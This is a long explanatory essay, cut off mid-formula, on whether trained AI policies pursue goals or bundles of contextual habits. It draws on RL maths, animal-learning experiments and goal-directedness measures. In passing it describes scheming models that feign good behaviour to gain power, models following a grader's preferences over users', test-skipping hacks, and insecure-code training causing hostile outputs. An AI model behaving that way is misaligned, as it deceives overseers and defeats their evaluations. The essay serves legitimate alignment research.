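# AI policies made of contextual heuristics with no unified goal

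## Policies, reward and goals

In machine learning, a policy is the mapping from what a system observes to the actions it takes. In a modern AI system, a neural network computes this mapping. It takes in a numerical description of the situation and outputs a probability for each available action. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training tunes. Developers can measure how well the resulting actions score, but they cannot tell from the score why the network takes them. The network may pursue a goal, choosing actions for their expected effect on some outcome. Or it may have many contextual heuristics, learned rules or habits that each influence action only when certain features of the situation are present, with no single aim behind them all. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because much of their work on dangerous systems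 assumes that a capable system has goals and starts by asking what they are.

### How training changes a network

The language models behind chatbots are policies too. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for such models, defines their states and actions in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. Software draws one token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

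Training begins with pretraining, in which the network receives the opening of a document and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training software then works out, for every weight, which way a tiny change would have made the true next token more probable. Those directions together form the gradient, and a small step along it is a gradient update. The network needs many internal mechanisms to predict well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a network can continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly only if some part of it carries out long multiplication. To continue a story in which one colleague asks another for a reference, and the other secretly wants the same job, it needs some model of what each of them wants.

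A network that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline for a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

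Those later stages are called post-training, and Lambert describes them as using three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the network to imitate sample answers token by token. Preference fine-tuning trains it to give whole responses that people prefer, usually using a second network trained to predict human ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

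In reinforcement learning the network writes several responses to a prompt, and a grader (a person, another network or a program that runs tests) attaches a number to each. That number is the reward. The training algorithm compares it with the average reward the policy earns in that state, and the difference is the advantage, A. For an action a in state s, to which the policy gives probability π(a | s), the update is

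change in weights ∝ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of weight change that would make the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way, so above-average actions become more likely and below-average actions less likely.

Reward enters this procedure only as a multiplier on the update. The network does not ordinarily receive it as an input. The software computes the reward after the response is complete, and when the network next runs, it has slightly different weights and no record of the score. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. If a network got an arithmetic problem right by copying a number out of the prompt rather than by multiplying, the update strengthens copying. An update can also build new connections, but it has to start from the computations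 the network already has. A network can go through this training without ever containing a representation of reward.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether advanced AIs will feign good behaviour to gain power, distinguishes the claim that training selects for high reward from the claim that the trained model has reward as its goal. The way reinforcement learning adjusts weights leaves open which internal objectives, if any, it creates. Carlsmith still thinks it natural to expect goals close to reward, because a model with such a goal would score well and developers can detect a goal like curiosity by building situations in which pursuing it lowers reward.

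Trained models may still take reward into account. Language models have already learned from a lot of text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen computations that involve those ideas. The best recent evidence that this happens comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers further trained two copies of one model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python while some other authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy's code followed the grader's supposed preference. When they repeated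 this with successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, later snapshots tended to follow the grader more. When the documents instead contrasted two authorities other than the grader, the difference between the copies stayed near zero. One late snapshot answered 4 when asked for a random odd number alongside a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

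A policy can come to act on reward, and in at least one important run it increasingly did. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from exploiting a grader, which a model can do out of a narrow habit. For example, it might always add the marker that causes difficult software tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward.

### Why good scores leave new situations open

Updates modify what is already in the network, so two policies that score equally well can have very different internals. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a model picked up in pretraining. The arithmetic of the update gives one reason to expect this, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works out for a policy with three actions.

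Suppose two of the three actions earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.6. But the push each action receives is its advantage times its probability, because actions that are rarely tried are rarely strengthened. The action that started at 0.3 gets a push of 0.18, and the other good action gets only 0.06. The first action's lead grows, which gives it a still larger share of the next push. Geodesic proves that in the idealized, continuous version of this process, the ratio between two equally good best actions always moves in favour of the one that started with the higher probability. With finite samples, chance in the first few draws can create the lead.

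The same mathematics applies if one replaces actions with cognitive patterns, meaning any computations in a network that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence in training. Geodesic's example has three patterns. The first usually fails the task, the second completes it reliably everywhere, and the third does as well as the second in training but badly outside it. Reward depends only on what the model does, so training cannot separate the two successful patterns, and whichever started with more influence comes to dominate. Runs with different starting mixtures looked identical throughout training but behaved differently in new situations.

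This holds only between patterns that score the same. Geodesic models a case where honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A policy that rarely cheats at the start first learns to work honestly, then shifts to cheating after enough further updates. Geodesic offers all this as a guide to intuition and does not claim to have shown it in language models, where the number of possible patterns is vastly larger.

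Trained systems show the basic effect. In the best-known case, which Højmark and colleagues cite, a game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. They also mention a program for spotting pneumonia that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. Training scores could not have exposed either fault. In the game, for example, running right always led to the coin during training.

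Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When they kept the code the same but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the code implies about the sort of character who would write it. Someone who inserts a flaw unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is following instructions. Whether or not this explanation is right, nearly identical training produced policies that behaved differently in new situations.

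Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, divide such failures into two kinds. In capability misgeneralization, the policy becomes incompetent when conditions change. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but advances a goal other than the intended one. Their example is an agent rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered boxes instead, the agent went on skilfully gathering keys, most of which were now useless. A habit of heading for any key in view would produce the same behavior, so the example doesn't establish that the agent wanted keys, even though the term "goal misgeneralization" suggests that it did.

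### Episodes and Carlsmith's four classes

Carlsmith's report classifies the models that training might produce by their goals, and the classification depends on when an episode ends. An intuitive episode is one natural unit of training, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith instead uses a stricter concept, the "incentivized episode", which is the period after an action within which its consequences can affect the gradient. Training would never penalize a model for ignoring what happens after that period. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter.

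Whether training encourages an agent to give up reward today for more tomorrow depends on what the gradient responds to, not on whether a day is called an "episode". Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Over a month, giving yields much more reward. Yet he reports that simple agents that learn by the kind of update described above settle on taking the 1, while some other algorithms can teach an agent to make the trade.

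A beyond-episode goal concerns consequences after the incentivized episode ends. Training can produce such a goal without favouring it. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in a ten-minute episode. The model might learn the goal of maximizing coins over all time, which could lead to the same behaviour during the episode as the goal of maximizing coins within it. Training would penalize the longer-term goal only where it led the model to give up coins during the episode to get more later.

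One more term is necessary. A model is training-gaming, in Carlsmith's usage, when it understands how its training works and deliberately aims at some part of the process that assigns reward. His four classes are then:

- A schemer games its training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It has a beyond-episode goal, which could be almost anything that power would serve.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker games its training because it values some part of the reward process for its own sake, such as a high rating from the grader, and only within the episode.
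- A training saint pursues the very thing that developers are rewarding. If they reward gold coins, it wants gold coins.
- A misgeneralized non-training-gamer pursues something else that happened to go along with reward, and does not aim at the reward process. If coins were the only gold objects in training, it might want gold objects of every sort.

All four can do well in training. In an environment with few gold coins and plenty of gold cupcakes, the saint still goes for the coins, while the misgeneralized model takes the cupcakes. Carlsmith compares the classes to engineers at a widget company who all get excellent performance reviews. One wants to make the widget the company asked for, and another is working on a slightly different design that the reviewers happen to like. A third simply enjoys good reviews, and a fourth wants them for what they will bring later. Højmark and colleagues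 use "reward-seeker" more broadly, for any model that acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer can count as one.

### Whether there is a goal at all

These definitions all assume a goal but differ over what it is. Carlsmith explicitly assumes AIs that can properly be understood as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. He says that this assumption is not innocuous, but sets the debate about it aside to ask which objectives such AIs would have. His often-repeated estimate, a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better than human model would be scheming to a substantial degree, applies only to a model that is already coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation. It does not include the probability that training produces such a model.

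Researchers disagree about what will motivate powerful AIs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists the main proposals: they will pursue reward for its own sake, they will have a combination of context-dependent patterns instilled by reward (roughly as shard theory proposes), or they will have some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these would produce behaviour that scores highly in reinforcement learning, so a high score is no evidence for one over another. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks plan towards internally represented goals. They expect such planning to become much more extensive, because it uses limited data efficiently and helps with long tasks. Their argument is about where training leads, so there could still be models, perhaps very capable ones, that do not plan this way extensively.

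A trained model may have no goal of the kind these classes presuppose. People sometimes act without one. Someone talking at a table with a plate of cookies on it may notice mid-sentence that she is holding one. She did not decide to take it, and may even have resolved that morning to eat none. She reached for it because cookies have tasted good in the past, and the movement from a nearby plate to her mouth has become a little more automatic each time. If the plate had been in the kitchen, she would not have got up to fetch one, as she might have if she had wanted a cookie. It would be odd to ask whether the reach served a love of sugar or some longer-term plan. The same woman can also spend the afternoon on her tax return, working steadily towards a result she has in mind and finding another way when a form is missing. Nobody can assume in advance how much of a trained network's behaviour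 resembles working on the tax return and how much resembles reaching for the cookie.

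## What separates a bundle of heuristics from a goal

The woman's reach for the cookie depended on a few features of her situation: a plate within arm's length and a conversation that held her attention. A simple model makes this kind of dependence exact. It describes each heuristic i by two functions. The gate, g_i(s), equals 1 when the heuristic is active in situation s and 0 when it is not, with values in between for partial activity. The vote, v_i(s, a), is a number for each action a, positive if the heuristic makes that action more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The policy adds up the active votes for each action and picks action a with probability

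π(a | s) = exp(Σ_i g_i(s) v_i(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Σ_i g_i(s) v_i(s, b))

The exponential turns every total into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all available actions b makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between totals. Adding one point to an action's total multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7.

For example, a robot whose charger has always stood in the blue corridor might have two habits for choosing whether to go forward or stop at each step. One adds 3 to the score for "go forward" when the robot's camera detects blue walls, and the other adds 4 to the score for "stop" when a person is near. When the robot is alone in the blue corridor, the scores are 3 and 0, so it goes forward with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. If a person is near it there, the scores are 3 and 4, so it stops with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73%. In an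 empty white corridor, neither habit is active, so the robot is equally likely to go forward or stop.

Nothing in this robot represents the charger. Training strengthened its habit of going forward at blue because doing so led to charging, which earned reward, but the habit only links a colour to a movement.

The formula is too general to define a bundle of heuristics, because it fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Any such policy can be written as a single heuristic that is always active and whose vote for each action is log π(a | s). A bundle with no unified goal must also have gates that each respond to a limited set of features, and votes that do not all come from one shared prediction of the actions' consequences.

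### Moving the charger

A second robot has a map. At each step, it checks whether going forward would start a route to the charger. It assigns a value of 4 to reaching the charger when its battery is low and 0 to stopping. It subtracts 1 for the energy used in driving and another 4 for driving close to a person. It then chooses using the same exponential formula, with these values in place of the vote totals. Alone in the blue corridor, going forward has a value of 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot does it 95% of the time. With a person near, the value falls to 4 − 1 − 4 = −1, so the robot stops 73% of the time.

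As long as the charger stays where it is and the battery is low, the two robots take each action with the same probability, so an observer could not tell them apart even from a million recorded training runs.

Now someone wheels the charger into the white corridor while both robots watch. The habit robot still goes forward 95% of the time when it faces the blue corridor. The planning robot goes forward there only 27% of the time, because doing so now has a net value of −1. When facing the white corridor, the planning robot goes forward 95% of the time and the habit robot 50%. Filling the battery also makes the robots behave differently, because it reduces the value of reaching the charger to 0.

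| Situation | Habit robot goes forward | Planning robot goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue corridor, charger there, battery low | 95% | 95% |
| The same, with a person near | 27% | 27% |
| Blue corridor, charger moved to the white one | 95% | 27% |
| White corridor, charger moved there | 50% | 95% |
| Blue corridor, charger there, battery full | 95% | 27% |

The planning robot shows that it is goal-directed by changing its actions when the route to the charger changes. But a tester has to choose a change that training did not cover. If training had often included full batteries, the habit robot could have acquired a third habit, which adds 4 to "stop" when the gauge reads full. It would then go forward only 27% of the time on a full battery, just like the planner, and still have no representation of the charger.

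The robot must also have detected that the charger moved. Otherwise, even a planner will drive down the blue corridor, because its map is out of date. And the tester has to observe the robot's behavior right away. If the habit robot keeps learning during fruitless trips down the blue corridor, the updates will weaken the habit until the robot behaves like a planner that detected the move.

### Rats, levers and wasps

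Animal psychologists faced this problem long before neural network researchers did. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because it has pressed so often in the same surroundings that they now trigger the movement. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for calling the pressing goal-directed, and each has a standard test. The pressing must reflect knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences, and the animal must want the outcome when it chooses.

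Outcome devaluation tests whether the rat's lever pressing depends on how much it currently wants the pellet. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. After the rat has learned to press the lever, the experimenters give it pellets separately and follow them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days. Then both groups can press the lever again, but it produces nothing. If the rats that dislike the pellets press less than the control group, they must have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty. If they press just as much, psychologists call the pressing a habit, even though these rats would refuse a pellet if offered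 one. The lever has to produce nothing during the test because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet would learn from that not to press, as the habit robot would learn from its fruitless trips.

The other test, contingency degradation, changes the relationship between the action and the reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* summarizes a design by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson in which an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then deliver the same food whether or not the animal presses, and an animal that tracks what its actions achieve presses less. For the robots, the equivalent would be to install chargers under every floor in the building. The planner would then have no reason to go to the blue corridor, but the habit robot would keep going there.

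The same movement by the same animal can pass these tests at one time and fail them at another. Lever pressing usually begins as a goal-directed action and can become a habit with practice, but the amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether it does. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the food pellets they were earning. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses had been enough to create a habit. The predictability of the reward also mattered. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet but remained goal-directed when only half of the tones did, even though the experimenters had equalized the number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward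 is certain.

The habit also doesn't replace the goal-directed action permanently. Bouton reports that moving a rat to a different place, or giving it unexpected rewards, can make its pressing sensitive to the value of the pellets again. He concludes that learning a habit inhibits the goal-directed behaviour in a particular context but leaves it intact. The rat therefore keeps both kinds of behaviour, and the context affects which one controls its lever pressing.

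The human evidence is more confused. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with a lot of training kept responding for food they no longer wanted, while people with little training stopped. But *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people by overtraining them and failed each time. The contingency test has also failed to detect habits in people, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025). *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem, arguing that experimenters have mistaken goal-directed actions for habits because they did not devalue the outcome enough. Someone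 who still wants the food a little has a good reason to keep working for it. Similarly, the planning robot might keep heading for its charger with the battery at 90%, and a careless tester would mistake that for habit.

A well-known story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* shows how easily people can read too much into one test. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then pulls the cricket in. The inspection looks like a sensible precaution, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she does this every time the cricket is moved, and one wasp is supposed to have done it forty times. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as an example of mechanical behaviour that only looks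 intelligent. In terms of the model, a cricket at the entrance opens the gate of a heuristic that votes for going in, even if the wasp has just been inside.

In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the observations and found that the results had been mixed all along, from Henri Fabre's report in 1879 to the last experimental study in 1985. Some wasps repeated the inspection many times, but others stopped after a few rounds and pulled the cricket straight in, so endless repetition was never the standard result. Even a wasp that behaved exactly as in the story would be rigid about only one step. She would still need some flexibility to find the cricket wherever the experimenter had put it and bring it back to the right place. A failed test shows that one piece of behaviour does not respond to one kind of change, which is too little to conclude that the whole animal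 is a bundle of reflexes.

No one has yet put a language model through a full version of the rat experiment, but Schulz and Scheuber have designed one. Researchers would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one briefly and the other at length. Then they would make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and observe each copy's choices without giving feedback. Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text saying that long practice makes habits persist, so it might produce the expected pattern because that text describes it. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give an untrained copy a written account of the training history and see whether it behaved the same way.

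### Why some utility function fits any behaviour

Every system's behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a function that assigns a number to each outcome, so defining a goal as maximising one can't replace these experiments. For a system that always takes the same action in the same situation, the function can assign 1 to whatever the system does there and 0 to everything else. This works for a stone, a broken thermostat and the wasp at her burrow. A similar construction works for the habit robot with its 95% and 73%. If the utility of action a in situation s is log π(a | s), choosing by the exponential formula reproduces the robot's probabilities exactly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) observes that any proposed measure needs some way around this trivial result, in which the utility function is so idiosyncratic that it merely copies the behaviour.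 The problem also affects arguments that an agent must have consistent preferences or lose out in a series of bad trades (a "money pump"), since consistency with some utility function rules out very little.

One can describe any policy as a set of heuristics or as the pursuit of a utility function, but the two descriptions may not work equally well. Dennett based his account of beliefs and desires on this difference. One can predict a system from its physical makeup, which he called the physical stance, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do, which he called the intentional stance. On his view, there is good reason to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

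*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The paper's most instructive example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The network can play well even without its usual search procedure, reacting to each board position with a move. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A purely reactive system can therefore be a strong candidate for the intentional stance.

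Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a function that it optimizes. Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table that gives an action for each of 24 contexts, defined by what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. An agent description names one of the balloons as the goal and allows for a certain rate of mistakes. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives the two kinds of description equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

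P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each term on the right is an average over all the descriptions of that kind. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because it would have been hard to get there at all by simple reactions. They favoured a device when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. By this calculation, saying that such a triangle "wants to avoid walls" adds nothing to a short rule about turning.

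In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. The observer strongly favoured the device description when considering only agents with one fixed goal. Also allowing for agents that occasionally switch goals led the observer to favour the agent description of the same behaviour, by an even larger margin.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues want a number that says how goal-directed a policy is, where Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that it is an agent. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares how well two models predict the policy. One model assumes that the system is pursuing a utility function U with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing further about it. The other picks actions entirely at random. For tasks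 that consist of a sequence of states and actions, the definition comes to

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here π_β is the policy that pursues U with competence β. For a single decision, it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a). |A| is the number of available actions, so 1/|A| is the probability of each action under random guessing. E_π is the average over the behaviour of the system under study, and the maximum selects the level of competence that best predicts this behaviour.

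MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure of goal-directedness with a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices is −0.50. Random guessing would give log(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went away from the cheese would score the same, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the behaviour relates to the cheese by accident, whether the mouse approaches or avoids it.

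The measure avoids the trivial utility function by restricting what U can depend on. An observer chooses some variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and considers only utility functions of those variables. This excludes functions that reward a system for doing whatever it does, unless the variables include the system's actions, in which case every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

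MEG can be applied to the two corridor robots with reaching the charger as the outcome, counting only decisions made with nobody near. During training both robots go forward 95% of the time, and both score 0.50. Once the charger is in the white corridor, the planner still scores 0.50 when it faces that corridor, while the habit robot, which goes forward half the time, scores 0. MEG therefore distinguishes the robots only after someone has moved the charger. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour in the situations where it is measured, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that watching how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

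In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that trying to measure goal-directedness objectively is a mistake. Much of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food, or to stop being hungry, and it may want the cheese now or want to secure it for later. Each is a different utility function, and the same run through the grid fits them all. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice in one grid, each having to guess what the other will do. The causal diagram MEG relies on then contains loops, and the calculations that can handle such loops quickly become too large to carry out. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone used to model it, not a property of the system.

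One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments supports the point about granularity. They rewarded an agent on a small grid for reaching any square in a goal region, and enlarged the region from one square to four. As the task became easier, the agent's score for pursuing the actual reward fell. But its score under the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded square and so looked as if its goal was that square in particular.

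Still, the two robots differ in a way that Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion does not affect. Their conclusion counts against treating a score as a fact about the system that is independent of the observer's choice of variables, which Orseau and colleagues never claimed (their paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency"). Observers who disagree about what the planner's goal is, or whether to call it a goal, will all see the planner turn away from the blue corridor after the charger has gone, and all see the other robot drive in. Many of the questions about the mouse can also be answered by experiment, for example by replacing the cheddar with mozzarella. There are always more such questions, so no finite set of experiments will determine a goal completely, but a developer who is worried about one particular change of circumstances can test that one.

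### Looking for a goal inside the system

The two robots differ internally before anyone moves the charger, and an engineer with the plans could tell them apart in training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post written as part of a research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes calling a system mechanistically goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The planning robot can be separated this way. If an engineer changes one entry to give the value of 4 to the loading dock instead of the charger, the same map and route-finding will take the robot to the loading dock. The habit robot has no such entry, so to send it there, an engineer would have to build new habits for the corridors on the way.

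The post's example is a program that solves mazes, which might use systematic search or just a good set of heuristics. A reply beneath the post correctly objects that these two programs would not behave identically, because there would be mazes that one could solve and the other could not. Even if they agree on every training maze, knowing which method the program uses helps predict what it will do in a new one. AlphaGo's policy network shows that the behavioural and mechanistic definitions can give different results. Its behaviour makes it a good candidate for an agent, but does not establish that it contains a separate representation of winning. The post leaves open how much "cached optimization" heuristics can hold, and whether a large enough collection of them could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments.

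Examining the network's internals could also help resolve an ambiguity in the devaluation test. An agent may keep responding for an outcome that is now worthless because the link from cue to response is strong enough to override everything else. Or it may be pursuing its goals badly because it has poor knowledge of which response leads to which outcome. In the experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose, researchers would silence the pathway from cue to response inside the network. The agent should then become sensitive to the outcome's value again if that pathway was the problem, but not if poor knowledge was. The experiment depends on this step because a simple task has many possible solutions, and behaviour alone is weak evidence of which one the agent uses. But researchers can silence the pathway only if the network has one that they can identify, and training may not keep habits and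 plans in separate places.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about internal evidence too. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so there may be no common sign to look for. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about planners, because the small networks only separated one cluster of points from another and had no goal to represent. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the test may have failed because of the kind of classifier they used. Their more interesting evidence comes from work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brain cells track how far the animal has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this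 work to mean that the mice don't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If so, a search for something like the robot's "charger" entry could find nothing in such an animal even though its behaviour was flexible.

Behavioural and internal evidence can also support each other. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. The model made more wrong moves on large and maze-like grids, which could mean either that it was not really aiming at the goal or that it had a poor map of the grid. The researchers also trained probes, small networks that read information out of a larger network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid. The reconstructions were blurry and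 often put the goal a square or two from its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. Some of that agreement must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and in open ground two of them often bring the goal closer. Even so, it suggests a good share of the mistakes came from a poor map, like the planning robot's mistake when it had not seen the charger move.

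### Heuristics that plan

The heuristics so far have been simple reactions, but in the gated-vote model a heuristic's vote can also be the result of a search. Suppose a third robot has the planner's map and route-finding but plans only when its camera detects blue. If a fallen shelf blocks the blue corridor, this robot finds a way round it. If someone moves the charger to the other end of the blue corridor, it turns around. In both cases it passes the test for goal-directedness. But if the charger moves to the white corridor, the robot stops planning as soon as the blue walls are out of view and goes back to choosing at random. People can also plan in some contexts and not others, as when a chess player calculates ten moves ahead at the board but never thinks about where her career is going.

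Suppose the gate widens gradually, so that the robot plans only in blue and white corridors, then in any corridor, then wherever the battery is low, then always. The robot starts with a clever habit and ends as the planning robot, but no single step turns one into the other. How far the search looks ahead is also a matter of degree. A robot might consider only its next move, or the next three moves plus a remembered estimate of how good each resulting position is, or every route to the end. So is how much the planning counts against other votes, since a planner whose vote is worth 3 will usually lose to a habit worth 4. Carlsmith's contrast between clean and messy goal-directedness concerns mixtures of this kind.

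Psychologists have come to a similar view of animals. Dolan and Dayan say goal-directed and habitual control are probably the two ends of a spectrum. In goal-directed control, the brain uses a model of the world to search a tree of possible actions and their consequences for the best branch. In habitual control, it relies on how well each action has turned out in the past, which takes far less computation but adapts slowly when something changes. Dolan and Dayan think the two probably operate at the same time and compete.

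GPT-OSS-20B also seems to combine habits with a process that steers towards a goal. In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between the model and the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. In the gated-vote model, a visible key would open the gate of a habit that votes for moving towards it, and those votes would add to the ones from whatever steers the model to the goal. That steering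 process is organized enough that the researchers could partly decode the model's next few moves in advance.

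## Shard theory and how reward builds habits

GPT-OSS-20B's detours to useless keys look like a habit left over from situations where keys were useful. Shard theory is an account of how such habits form and how they might grow into what people would call values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI safety researchers, set it out in 2022, mainly as a theory of humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, their brain releases reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. This creates a "friendship shard", which influences later decisions in similar situations. Udell and Noosphere89 define shards more generally as computations in a brain or artificial network that steer behaviour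 and are active only in certain contexts.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner assume that the local wiring of the cortex is mostly random at birth, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense and think next, and that simple inborn circuits release reward for things like tasting sugar when hungry.

Shard theory's main example is a hungry baby who happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and take a sip. The sugar triggers reward, and the baby's brain performs credit assignment, in which it identifies computations that led to the reward and makes them more likely to occur in similar situations. After enough sips, the baby has a reflex that moves her arm towards a pouch in the middle of her view.

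The update rule for reinforcement learning shows why a habit like this starts out tied to its context. Suppose that in the gated-vote model, heuristic i adds a fixed vote w_i(a) for action a whenever its gate is open. When the learner takes action a in situation s, the rule changes that vote by

change in w_i(a) ∝ A(s, a) × g_i(s) × (1 − π(a | s))

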